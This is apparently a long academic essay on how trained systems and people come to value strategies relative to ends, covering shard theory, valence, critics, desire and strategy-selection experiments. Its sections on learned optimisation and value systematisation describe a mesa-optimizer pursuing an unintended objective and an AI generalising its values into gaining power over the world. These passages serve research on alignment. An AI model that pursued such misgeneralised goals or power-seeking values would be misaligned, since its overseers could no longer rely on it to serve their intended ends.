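Concepts have valence too. Byrnes calls a person's liking for the concept "ice cream" a learned heuristic, rather than a judgement about any particular plan. The more a plan involves or pattern-matches to ice cream, the more likely the person is to want to carry it out. Pattern matching over an internal representation of a plan could therefore produce an evaluation of that plan, even if the person has never considered it. Byrnes thinks we need such heuristics, but that they are unreliable for broad concepts. "Religion" covers both ancient Shinto rituals and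 a Pope-themed souvenir that he once bought, and few people would, on reflection, approve of everything in between or disapprove of all of it.

He suggests that the brain's learned estimate of a thought's valence is roughly a weighted sum:

estimate ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here each v is the learned valence of one piece of the thought, and each a is that piece's current weight. For the thought of a teddy bear on a bed, the pieces might include this particular bear, teddy bears in general and fuzzy things.

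The sum has the same form as the robot's simple value estimates, so it too can rank the routes differently for different ends only if one of its pieces already combines route and end, such as "arriving late". A three-minute deadline would add that piece to the thought of taking route B and so lower the thought's valence. The part of the brain that generates thoughts would then be mainly responsible for relating the strategy to the end, because it has to predict the late arrival.

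The sum has apparent exceptions. Someone who hates traffic may like the thought of avoiding traffic, even though it contains the concept "traffic". Byrnes suggests that they are mostly picturing clear roads. He also suggests that when someone enjoys the thought of an enemy's defeat, an innate drive is overriding the learned estimate. He says he has not worked out all the details, and exceptions like these make the theory harder to refute. A fair test would avoid both exceptions. Experimenters could pair a neutral symbol with rewards and then add it to various plans. If the symbol made some plans much more attractive and others less attractive, with no innate drive involved, the sum would be wrong.

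Byrnes traces all valence back to *innate drives*, circuits specified by the genome that respond to things such as pain, or food when one is hungry. Valence then spreads by a process related to temporal-difference learning. If opening Twitter often leads to a "like" notification, opening Twitter takes on some of the notification's valence. The same happens when one thought regularly leads to another, even without any event in the outside world. A strategy can therefore become appealing just because thinking about it keeps bringing its results to mind.

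People can also evaluate their own evaluations. A smoker who wants to quit may find the thought of a cigarette appealing but the thought "I have an urge to smoke" unwelcome, because the urge gets in the way of quitting. Byrnes notes that the values people profess tend to reflect how they want to see themselves and may have little influence on what they do.

### Preferences as the output of a critic

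A closely related proposal is that human preferences are the outputs of a critic, the part of a learning system that estimates value. If someone values freedom, the critic gives a high estimate when a plan activates their concept of freedom. The same mechanism would rate temporary subgoals, such as finishing one function in a computer program. Deep values and subgoals would then differ only in degree. But the best evidence for a critic in the brain comes from animals that expect food within seconds, so applying the idea to freedom is an extrapolation.

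One objection is that the critic would probably respond very strongly to a first dose of heroin, yet most people who have never tried heroin don't want it. The part of the brain that selects actions may have learned to avoid it, in which case a researcher who examined only the critic would miss the preference. Defenders reply that the critic also rates the consequences people foresee, such as withdrawal and a life spent looking for the next dose, and that these outweigh the high.

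An experiment could help decide between the two explanations by changing only the critic's estimates. If the person's choices changed at once, the critic would be controlling them. If the old choices continued until further learning altered them, at least part of the preference would be stored outside the critic.

Daydreaming raises another difficulty. If the mere thought of freedom produced a reward, a person could enjoy imagining it and never pursue it. Defenders say the critic learns to distinguish imagining an outcome from planning to bring it about, because a person who only imagines dinner stays hungry. Sceptics doubt that this learning would be enough if the critic could attach value to any idea at all. They think its values would need a fixed link to basic needs.

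### A search with its own objective

Training might also produce a system that searches for good plans by a standard of its own. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, begin by noting that a learning algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches for network settings that score well. The network it produces is usually not an optimiser. For example, training reduces an image classifier's errors, but the classifier does not search for anything when it labels a photograph.

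A network could learn to run a search itself. In that case, Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer* and the network a *mesa-optimizer*. They use *inner alignment* for the problem of what the network's objective will be and how to align it.

Suppose that in training, every desk stands on a blue carpet and there are no other blue carpets. A robot that searches for the best route to a blue carpet would earn full reward. It would rank routes by how well they lead to a carpet, and would correctly change the ranking if the carpet moved. Its evaluations would be relative to an end, but not the one the programmers intended.

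Now someone moves the carpet to a storeroom and blocks the usual corridor. A robot with only a set of habits would probably get stuck. A mesa-optimizer would work out a route to the storeroom from any starting point, even if that route had never earned it a reward. The theory predicts this combination of a wrong destination and competent new routes. If the robot could no longer find its way whenever its surroundings changed, that would be evidence against an internal search. Finding new routes would be weaker evidence for one, since a goal-conditioned value function can also guide a system along new routes without searching.

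Hubinger and colleagues leave open when learned algorithms will be optimisers, so they do not claim that training normally produces them. Shard theorists, by contrast, expect ordinary training to produce an uneven collection of influences, called shards, with no single objective. Both accounts could be right about different systems, or about the same system at different stages, because large shards may learn to plan.

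### From many values to a few

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* suggests how such a collection might become more unified. Ngo uses "values" for concepts an agent finds desirable in themselves, "goals" for outcomes that realise those values, and "strategies" for ways of achieving the goals. An agent will typically drop a strategy once it stops being useful. But Ngo doubts that motivations divide cleanly into instrumental and final ones, and he treats goals as the fuzzy area in between.

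He expects advanced AI systems to acquire values such as obedience, curiosity and stockpiling resources early in training, which are closely connected to the strategies that earned high reward. He does not explain in detail how strategies become values, but shard theory could fill that gap. If reward strengthened the tendency to stockpile, that tendency could persist without serving any further purpose.

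In the next step, value systematisation, the agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling might come to value gaining power over the world. Ngo compares this to the way Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. The agent has to balance simplicity against *conservatism*, which here means preserving the values it already has.

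This process can turn a final end into an instrumental one. In one of Ngo's examples, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, someone who cares above all about maximising welfare. They conclude that honesty matters only for its effects and start lying whenever it is useful.

Ngo also describes *value concretization*, a process that makes values narrower. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and is then trained further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward, and if this narrower value is simpler to represent, it may replace the broader one. Money, which the AI had valued only as a kind of resource, would then have become an end in itself.

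A commenter on the essay asks why an agent would ever make such a change. An agent that cares about Alice and Bob may find it useful to improve the whole economy, but only as a means of helping them, and an ideal agent would never forget this. The commenter thinks humans drift towards broader values because they lose track of which of their aims were instrumental.

Ngo agrees that such drift is probably part of the explanation, but he thinks broader values also fill real gaps. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may not have decided what to do when the two conflict, or even what counts as a lie. A simpler value supplies an answer. This reply works for values that are vague or in conflict, but it does not show why an agent with clear preferences about Alice and Bob should abandon them.

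Another commenter points out that people can also resolve conflicts by adding exceptions. Chess experts, for instance, develop finer and more numerous rules with experience. If Ngo is right, an agent that faces many conflicts between its values should increasingly follow one simple principle, even where the principle overrides something it used to value. Evidence that its choices became harder to summarise would count against his idea. Ngo concedes that the idea is speculative and notes that people rarely systematise their tastes in food.

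### The argument that final ends cannot be learned

All these theories allow learning to change what a system ultimately wants, at least in some loose sense. There is an old argument that this is impossible. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, traces it to Aristotle and Hume and restates it for machines. He begins with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It learned to value its queen, but it would sacrifice the queen to win, so the queen has only instrumental value for it. Could it have learned to value winning in the same way? The argument runs roughly as follows:

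1. Learning is purposeful. If a cosmic ray happens to improve someone's brain, that person has not learned anything.
2. Purposeful change needs feedback, which measures how far the system is from where it should be.
3. Feedback of this kind presupposes a standard.
4. If a system adjusts an end to meet some further standard, the end was only a means of meeting that standard.

The standard is therefore the real final end, and the system did not learn it. Petersen quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom applying this to reinforcement learning. According to Bostrom, the system learns better estimates of instrumental value, while its final value remains its fixed reward function.

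Petersen accepts much of this but thinks a system can still learn a final end by making it more specific. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The goal never changes, but the machine can learn a lot about what the goal requires. Similarly, we might say that Dickens's Scrooge always wanted happiness and discovered that it lay in good cheer rather than in hoarding money.

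In Petersen's account, coherence guides this process, meaning the best overall fit between a system's beliefs and aims. Someone who can't reach the grapes may look for a ladder or stop wanting them, depending on what else they believe and want. Petersen concedes that coherence could be called the fixed and unlearnable goal of such a system. In that respect the original argument still holds, although his account allows the system's more concrete final ends to change.

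He also proposes a way to build a system with a rich final end, by giving it many simple ones that conflict. His illustration is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between posts at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen invents some scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple total | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
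| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 6.1 | 6.9 |

The last two columns are weighted averages. Raiffa's choice depends on the weights, and Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because some weightings really are better for them than others. If so, there must be something more complex, like happiness, that the simple values only partly capture. A machine rewarded for smiles, laughter, contented sighs and reports of happiness might likewise come to look for the one thing they all indicate.

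That prediction conflicts with shard theory, which suggests that a simple agent would end up valuing smiles, laughter and sighs separately. Ngo's account could explain how the separate values might later merge, but not necessarily into happiness. Petersen acknowledges that finding the right mixture would be difficult. He also warns that a system able to revise its ends might revise them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy.

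The other theories suggest a more direct reply to the argument, namely that the standard guiding the change need not be an end of the system that changes. In shard theory, the sugar circuit determines what gets strengthened, but the baby wants juice. Byrnes says explicitly that innate drives are not goals. Goals such as getting out of debt consist of learned concepts, whereas a drive is a circuit that emits signals in certain situations. In learned optimisation, the standard belongs to the training algorithm, and the network's own objective may differ from it.

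The critic proposal is harder to defend against the argument. If a preference is only an estimate of future reward, Bostrom can say that reward is still the only final value. Someone could similarly object that simplicity and conservatism are the real final ends in Ngo's theory, and he does call them "meta-values". But they govern how an agent's values change, and an agent could be subject to them without trying to be simple or conservative.

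A defender of the argument still has one good response. If the standard lies outside the system, then by the first two premises the system has not learned its new end. Something else has changed the system, as a surgeon might. This is a fair point about the word "learn", and it matters if the question is whether the system had a reason to adopt the end. But the argument limits only how a system could justify its ends to itself. It does not show that training cannot give a system a new final end.

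### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ on what the system evaluates, where the evaluation is located, and when an instrumental preference has become final.

| Theory | What the system evaluates | Where the evaluation sits | When an instrumental preference becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Plans, by whether they lead to things that past rewards involved | In many circuits, each active in certain contexts | When the tendency no longer depends on the purpose it first served |
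| Valence | Whole thoughts, including thoughts about oneself | In one signal, set by a learned estimate and innate drives | Gradually, as the strategy takes on valence of its own |
| Preferences as critic outputs | Situations and predicted outcomes | In the critic | Never sharply, since the difference is one of degree |
| Learned optimisation | Possible plans, by the network's own objective | In a search inside the trained network | When training makes the means itself the objective of the search |
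| Value systematisation | Actions, by values that themselves change | In learned representations of values, with no fixed location | When the broader value behind it disappears |

Suppose the robot has used one corridor for months because it was the quickest way to the desk. A new door then opens a faster route, and the robot's world model includes the door. A system that searches for the quickest way to the desk would switch immediately. A system with a corridor shard would still tend to take the corridor, especially when it was in view. If training had made the corridor itself the objective of a search, the robot would go out of its way to get there, even when it had nothing to deliver.

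An outdated value estimate could keep the system using the corridor for a while, so continued use would not show that the corridor had become a final end. Testing whether the system acts to keep the preference would be more informative. A smoker who wants to quit would gladly take a pill that removed the craving, but most people would refuse one that made them care less about their children, even if it would make their lives easier.

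## Whether a learned evaluation counts as a value judgement

A critic can accept that training leaves a delivery robot with a number for each route, and that the robot chooses by those numbers, and still deny that it *judges* route B to be better. The usual reason is that the robot only matches patterns. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. To judge that a strategy suits an end is to take a view of how the two are related, and such a view can be mistaken.
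2. A trained system responds to a configuration only because similar configurations appeared in its training.
3. Responding for that reason is not taking a view.

It would follow that trained systems never judge strategies, however well they choose. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which people accept for two reasons. Some think that judging requires reasoning and that matching is only association. Others don't object to the process, but think that a pattern-matcher has no standard by which it could itself be mistaken, just as a slow clock shows the wrong time without misjudging it.

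### Whether matching is the wrong kind of process

In the 1960s, many theorists thought that only innate, rule-governed structures could explain how people reason about any subject and produce endless new sentences. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe how language models weakened that view. The models start without such structures and learn statistical patterns from text, yet they write more fluently than rule-based programs ever did. Chai and Railton point out that the networks' many layers let them contain patterns of patterns, which work rather like categories. They think this can help the models answer "What if?" questions, though they call the ability relatively shallow so far.

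Matching can operate on categories as well as surface features. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives an example from DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program's internal representations of screens with similar values were close together even when the screens looked different, while those of screens that looked alike but differed in value were further apart. Sotala suggests that human values are likewise concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards.

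The example shows that a learned representation can sort situations by how favourable they are. But training had shaped these representations to predict value, so some such sorting is unsurprising. The program also had only one end in each game, a high score, so we can't tell whether it could sort the screens differently for another end.

Another reply to the critic is that people's evaluations also come from a mechanism. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) argues that minds continually rate things as better or worse, as well as representing how they are. Haas calls this *valuation*. It is *subpersonal*, meaning that it happens in the mind's machinery without the person setting out to do it. It also depends on the person's goals, so coffee has value for someone who wants a productive morning but not for someone who wants a good night's sleep. Valuation covers both stored values and those the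 mind works out when needed.

Haas thinks the function of valuation is to select what a person perceives, attends to, remembers and does. One of her examples is binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different image and the person experiences the two alternating. People tend to see one image first or for longer if experimenters have linked it with a reward or linked the other image with a punishment.

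She claims that valuation is widespread in the mind, and says that enough clear cases of selection without valuation would refute this. She declines to defend two stronger claims: that valuation guides all selection, which a single counterexample would overturn, and that valuation comes before perception and thought, which she thinks no evidence could refute.

If Haas is right, the critic can't deny that the robot judges just because a mechanism produces its evaluations. But this doesn't show that the robot does judge. The critic can still say that judging is what people do with the results of valuation, such as deciding to ignore a craving for coffee at midnight. The rivalry experiments also show only that past reward affects selection, which would be true of a habit as well.

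### What would make an evaluation mistaken

An internal state can be a description, such as "Route B succeeds 95% of the time", which is false if the true figure is 60%. It can also be an instruction, such as "Take route B", which may be unwise but can't be false. It is often hard to tell which kind of state a system has. Butlin notes in the abstract of *Directive Content* (on PhilPeople) that we don't know what makes a state an instruction to act rather than a description of the action's value.

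Of the two kinds of robot from reinforcement learning theory, one learns by policy gradient and acquires tendencies that are at most instructions, while the other learns values, which are estimates that can be wrong. Chai and Railton include learning from such errors among seven capacities that together make up agency. They regard every action as an experiment, because its outcome may differ from what the agent expected.

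Correction can also happen inside a network whose weights no longer change. This answers a reply the critic may make, that the training program does the correcting and usually stops before anyone uses the network. Butlin's example is *algorithm distillation*, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer can link rewards with the observations and actions that preceded them, which affects what it does next.

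A standard can also come from a state's function. A heart that doesn't pump is failing, whatever anyone thinks of it. Shaw (2021) argues in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do* that basic desires, in virtue of their biological function, attune people to their reasons for action. Training might similarly give functions to a network's states, since it keeps whatever contributed to reward.

One objection is that the programmers set this standard by choosing the reward, whereas nobody assigns points to animals. Haas cites a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people generate some of their own rewards by measuring how close they are to goals they have set for themselves, such as getting married. This is a real difference, but it concerns ends rather than means. A courier can misjudge the way to an address that her employer picked. Whether route B suits an end depends on the route and the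 end, not on who chose the end, so the robot could be wrong about means without having any ends of its own.

The critic could still insist that a judge must be able to treat its own views as wrong, not just be wrong. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent with one another. Suppose the robot rates route B at 0.95, but its trip records show that B failed six of the last ten times. If the robot detected the conflict and lowered the rating, it would be applying a standard to its own evaluation. That would answer the objection about error, even if every step of the process were pattern matching.

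### Evaluating a route and wanting something

Whether a robot wants to reach the desk, and doesn't just judge the best way there, depends on the theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that the only essential feature of desire is a disposition to act. If Nora desires tea, it is because she is disposed to get some, and any pleasant thoughts of tea are side effects. By this standard, a robot that reliably makes its way to the desk could easily count as wanting to get there.

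In a well-known example, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good about doing so. He doesn't want to hear music or news. It seems odd to say that this disposition gives him any reason to turn on a radio. Smithies and Weiss conclude that desires provide reasons only insofar as they are dispositions to have feelings, such as attraction and aversion. Whether an artificial system could have conscious feelings is a separate question from whether it evaluates strategies.

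The reward-based theory of desire can exclude the radio man without appealing to feelings. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, distinguishes theories of desire by whether they take its essence to be action, pleasure or reward-based learning. He defends the learning view, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly. On this view, roughly, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, so that representing it tends to produce a signal that drives learning. The radio man's disposition need not involve such a signal.

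Schroeder's argument in *Three Faces of Desire* rests on equating two senses of "reward", according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In ordinary speech, people are rewarded when they get something they desire, while in learning theory a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour. If the two senses refer to the same natural kind, learning theory can reveal what desire is, much as chemistry revealed what water is.

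That step is less secure for artificial systems, because points can reinforce the robot's behaviour even if the robot does not represent deliveries as rewards. On the reward theory, the robot would desire to arrive only if its own representation of arriving produced the learning signal. It would not desire route B for its own sake, however highly it rated B, because taking B only predicts the signal. A language model that has stopped learning is a hard case for this theory, since it may no longer have a learning signal.

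Butlin raises a different objection in the PhilPeople abstract of *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, where he argues that his own account separates desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, better than Schroeder's does.

### Evaluations that feed further thought

Where an evaluation occurs in a system's processing may also matter. For each screen, the final step of the Atari program DQN's network is to calculate a value for every available action. Butlin compares these values to feelings of motivation, because they are the output of the whole process of evaluating actions, not an input to further cognition. He contrasts them with the evaluations in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of AlphaGo's networks evaluates possible future positions, and those evaluations change how likely the program is to choose the moves that lead there.

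Butlin asked which states could be pleasant or unpleasant experiences if they were conscious, and he presents this condition as tentative. But the contrast also helps with judgement. If the robot's processing ends with a high value for turning left, it can only use that value to turn left. A rating of 0.95 for route B that its other processes can use also lets it decide whether to promise a delivery or send a second robot as a backup.

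The boundary between the two cases is not sharp. DQN's action values feed into one more step, which picks the largest. Language models blur the boundary further. Whatever a model writes about a plan becomes part of its input for the next word, so its written verdict can affect later processing even if no evaluation inside the network did so before.

### Language agents and their goals

A language agent is a language model embedded in a program that stores observations, plans and goals as text and feeds them back to the model. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most leading theories of mind imply that such agents have desires. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities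 they would like, and used their answers in the plan.

According to dispositional theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the party planner acted that way. Interpretationists say that a system has desires if treating it as a rational agent makes good sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little besides the party would unify the planner's many conversations that day. Representationalists also require an internal state with the right content and causal powers. The candidate for that state is a sentence in the agent's memory, which the program uses to produce plans.

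However, the wording of the sentence doesn't determine its content. A programmer could store every goal as its opposite and reverse it each time the model read it. The agent would behave exactly as before, but anyone who opened the memory file would misread its goals. On a representationalist view, researchers would therefore have to look at how the program uses the sentence.

Butlin agrees that the Smallville characters are agents, because they can learn to choose outputs that help achieve their goals. But he doubts that they have desires. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on the dispute, attributes to him two extra conditions for having desires. The first is that the system must choose its actions by practical reasoning, a process that counts as failing when the actions don't serve the goal. The underlying model learned to predict text, and whether it learned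 practical reasoning in the process is an open empirical question.

He also requires that the agent acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. For example, frustration can lead people to revise desires that clash. According to the slides, the Smallville characters fail this condition because their designers fixed their goals and because the characters reflect on memories rather than goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe this reflection more generously, as including generalisations about the characters' own values.

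The coherence condition may be too strict for desire in general, since a smoker's craving is surely a desire even if it conflicts with everything else she wants. Practical reasoning matters more for judging strategies. A system whose goals never change could still be good at working out which means serve them.

Some doubts concern language models specifically. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that the models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses. If so, a model that writes "route B is better" might only be passing on human judgements. They partly defend the view, but argue that it fails when a model refers to something new. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object that language agents, even with external memory and tools, are too unpredictable for us to assume that they sustain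 coherent goals. That would weaken the dispositional case, because a disposition has to hold across many circumstances. But researchers can measure how stable an agent's goals are, and the results may differ between agents.

### Judging whole plans

A system that evaluates routes may still be evaluating the wrong thing. Pollock argues that an agent has to judge a plan by all its effects, including side effects. Because one plan can also change the value of another, an agent must judge a new plan by its effect on the whole set of plans.

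Suppose the robot has no deadline but has two parcels to deliver and seven minutes of battery. The second delivery takes four minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, whether or not the first one worked. For the first parcel alone, route B is better because it succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 70% for route A. But B takes six minutes, which leaves too little charge for the second parcel. Taking A therefore delivers an average of 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50 parcels, while taking B delivers 0.95. A robot that rated each route only by its chance of delivering the current parcel would wrongly choose B.

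Pollock also argues that an agent could store its evaluations as numbers but not as a ranking of every combination of features. If 150 simple features of a situation matter to the agent, that ranking would need at least 2^300 entries, far more than any brain could hold. If the agent instead stores a number for each feature and adds the numbers when it needs them, about 300 entries are enough. It can record exceptions separately, such as ice cream losing its appeal after a dill pickle. Ranks can't be stored this way because they can't be added together.

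This is a good argument that an agent in a complex world must compute most of its preferences from something more compact. It doesn't prove that the agent computes them from stored values, because a neural network can also represent a policy without listing every case. Stored values are also more compact only if most features contribute independently. As the example of the robot with deadlines showed, routes and ends don't combine that way, so such a system would need many exceptions or better features.

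Pollock complained that AI researchers assumed agents could assign values to states of affairs but said little about where those values came from. Researchers have made only limited progress on this for agents that explicitly represent beliefs, desires and intentions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, a 2025 survey, found only a few systems that learn desires from data, and none in its sample that learned to generate new desires from current beliefs and intentions.

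### Values in how an agent divides up possibilities

Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of an agent's values lie outside its ratings, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings match her new beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?". If she asked "spicy or non-spicy?" instead, she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former religious life.

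In reinforcement learning terms, Masha's question reflects her *state space*, the way she divides the world into situations and her options into actions. A learned value Q(s, a) exists only for the situations and actions included in that division. In Aronowitz's example, two friends play tic-tac-toe. The experienced player keeps track of the board and the overall score, because people take more risks when they are ahead. The novice watches the board and her opponent's face. They are playing the same game, but they face different decision problems and may choose differently even if everything else in their minds is the same.

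The robot could have something similar. Suppose it spent months under strict deadlines and learned to sort trips into "on time" and "late". Its owners then drop the deadlines, and further training makes the two categories equal in value. A probe for value would find no trace of the old end. But the robot still sorts trips by punctuality and ignores whether the corridor is crowded, which now matters more.

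It is less clear that this makes punctuality one of the robot's values. Aronowitz acknowledges that the ways people divide up possibilities have many sources, including the layout of buildings, errors and bias. The robot's categories could just be left over from old training. She also limits her argument to agents with limited computing power, since an ideal agent's evaluation of an option need not depend on how it divides up the possibilities. Still, her argument gives researchers a practical reason to look beyond any single value signal, because the categories influence what the robot does whether or not we call them values.

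### Tests for the robot

These positions lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers alter the robot or its task.

| Claim about the robot | Experiment | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its evaluation selects the route | Raise its internal rating of A and change nothing else | It still takes B |
| It can correct its own evaluation | Break the lift on route B and let several trips fail | Its rating of B stays at 0.95 |
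| Its evaluation feeds further thought | Lower its rating of B, then ask whether it can promise a delivery by B | Its promise stays the same |
| It judges whole plans | Add a second parcel and a limited battery | It still picks the best route for the first parcel alone |
| It desires to arrive, on the reward theory | While it can still learn, make it represent arriving when it has not arrived | It becomes no more likely to repeat what it had just done |
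| It revises its desires for coherence | Give it two goals that keep frustrating each other | It never changes either goal |
| Its categories carry some of its values | Change how it groups situations and keep its ratings the same | Its choices stay the same |

The first four experiments test whether the robot judges strategies. They should use deadlines and battery limits that were absent from training. The two experiments on desire are independent of these, so a robot could pass the first four and fail both.

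The experiment on categories is harder to interpret. If regrouping situations changes the robot's choices, the categories affect what it does, but that might only be because they hide information it needs. It would be better evidence that the categories carry a value if the robot kept sorting trips by punctuality even when it had the information and training to sort them more usefully.

A critic who thinks matching is the wrong kind of process could accept all these results and still deny that the robot judges anything. The critic would then have to identify something that people do when they compare two routes and the robot does not.

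## Evidence from humans and animals

People are the clearest case of learners that choose strategies to suit their ends. A shopper grabs the brand she knows when she is in a hurry, but reads the labels when she has time. Psychologists' experiments on how people come to make such choices show how far learned estimates can explain them.

### Learning which rule to use

Someone guessing which of two companies' shares will do better may have several clues about each company, some more reliable than others. One rule, *take-the-best*, uses only the most reliable clue on which the companies differ. Another, *weighted-additive*, multiplies every clue by its reliability and adds up the results. Take-the-best is quicker, and it works well where a single clue is enough to decide most cases.

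In *SSL*, Rieskamp and Otto (2006) ran four studies to test whether people learn from feedback which rule to use. In one kind of task, participants chose repeatedly between investments. Their answers improved substantially with feedback. In all four studies, after enough practice, the rule that performed best also best predicted participants' answers.

Rieskamp and Otto explain this with a theory called strategy selection learning. Each rule i has an expectation q(i), which starts from past experience. The person picks a rule with probability

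p(i) = q(i) / (sum of q over all the rules)

and then adds whatever the rule earned to its q. The theory predicted people's answers better than three extended versions of it, and better than a rival theory in which people compare each case with remembered ones.

In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp (2008) applied the theory to an earlier experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which 24 people each judged 180 pairs of shares. A correct answer earned 7 pence, and each of six clues cost 1 penny. Buying all six left a profit of at most 1 penny, while guessing blindly earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who had worked this out would have bought few clues from the start. Yet the fitted starting preferences favoured weighted-additive by 0.59 to 0.41, and Rieskamp concluded that people learned to be frugal rather than planning to be. Even at the end, Newell and colleagues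 classed only 11 of the 24 as using take-the-best. *The environment matters*, a study of 240 people working alone or in pairs, also concluded that weighted-additive was the default, which participants had to unlearn when take-the-best worked better.

The expectation q adds up a rule's payoffs instead of averaging them, so it is closer to the strength of a habit and does not estimate how good the rule is. If each success earns 1 point and both rules start near zero, a rule that succeeds 60 times in 100 ends up with about 60 points, while one that succeeds 9 times in 10 ends up with about 9. Rieskamp also warns that nobody can observe these strategies directly. Researchers infer them from the clues people look at and the answers they give, and a theory without any strategies might fit just as well.

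### Predicting how a strategy will do

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn something more useful, namely how well each strategy is likely to do on the problem in front of them. The value of a strategy is then

expected benefit − (cost of time × expected time)

The model values a person's time at what they could otherwise be earning. This has the same form as the delivery robot's score when each minute on the road carries a penalty. In the model, people predict the benefit and the time from weighted sums of the problem's features, and they adjust the weights after each attempt.

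Psychologists had earlier suggested that people explicitly analyze the costs and benefits of their strategies. But a complete analysis would usually take longer than using the most accurate strategy. The person would also need a strategy for doing the analysis, another for choosing that one, and so on. A quick learned estimate avoids both problems. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a small neural network for each strategy could compute this estimate in a fraction of a second. If so, people judge strategies at least in part by pattern matching. But their experiments measured only choices, so they do not show that the brain contains such networks.

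In the first experiment, 100 people learned two ways to sort a list of numbers. *Cocktail sort* passes back and forth along the list, swapping neighbours in the wrong order. It is fast for lists that are short or nearly sorted, but very slow for long lists in reverse order. *Merge sort* combines small sorted groups into larger ones, and takes about the same time whatever the starting order. Participants practised on lists of up to 32 numbers, then chose a method for each of 18 new lists of up to 64 numbers.

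| New lists | Faster method | How often people chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 82% |
| Long, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 30% |
| Short, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 27% |

Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was faster than where it was slower, compared with the 70.5% that Lieder and Griffiths's model predicted. Strategy selection learning could not explain the pattern, because it learns which method works best on average, and cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists.

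Many of the test lists were longer than any of the practice lists, so the participants could not simply have remembered which method had worked. But they had carried out both methods step by step, so some may have worked out why a reversed list needs so many swaps instead of relying on a learned prediction.

Lieder and Griffiths also describe an older experiment that resembles giving the robot a deadline. Payne and colleagues (1988) had people choose between gambles whose payoffs stayed hidden until they clicked on them. Some trials had a 15-second limit and others had none, in random order. Under the limit, people concentrated more on the payoffs for the most likely outcome, as the quicker decision rules require. They received no feedback, so they did not learn this switch during the experiment. They may have learned it earlier, since every adult has met many deadlines.

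People also learn when thinking is worth the time. Lieder and Griffiths gave another 100 participants three rounds of gambles, each lasting four minutes. The best approach was to choose at random when every payoff was high and to skip all other gambles. The share of gambles that participants looked into fell from 37% to 19%, and they earned more points per second.

To check whether boredom explained the earlier result, the researchers ran the reverse experiment, with 144 participants in the analysis. After two lucrative rounds, small gambles became the only way to win points. The share of these gambles that participants looked into rose from 49% to 59%, while they inspected fewer payoffs on gambles that could only lose. Boredom would not explain why effort increased only on the gambles where it could help, although the change in how many payoffs people inspected was small.

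How people choose a strategy depends on how they describe the problem to themselves. Someone who never notices whether a list is nearly sorted cannot use this to choose a sorting method. *Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance* (2025) points out that theories of strategy selection often neglect the role of these descriptions.

### Habit and looking ahead

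People and animals can choose by stored values or by working out where each option leads. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that these two methods compete, and that the one with the less uncertain estimate controls the choice. For example, a courier new to a building has few past trips to go on, so she does better to study the floor plan. After hundreds of trips, her stored values are reliable, and planning every turn adds little. Selecting between the two methods is itself a choice between strategies, though Lieder and Griffiths note that researchers have yet to extend such models to strategy selection in general.

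Many psychologists have linked deliberate judgements with looking ahead, and automatic judgements with stored values. In *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) illustrate this view with a driver who prefers one motorway exit because it leads to the cheapest petrol. If she hears that another station is now cheaper, her deliberate judgement should favour the other exit at once, while her gut feeling should still favour the old one.

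Melnikoff and Kurdi tested this in three experiments with 2,572 people in total. They measured automatic evaluations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort pictures and words by pressing one of two keys. People tend to respond faster when something they like shares a key with pleasant words.

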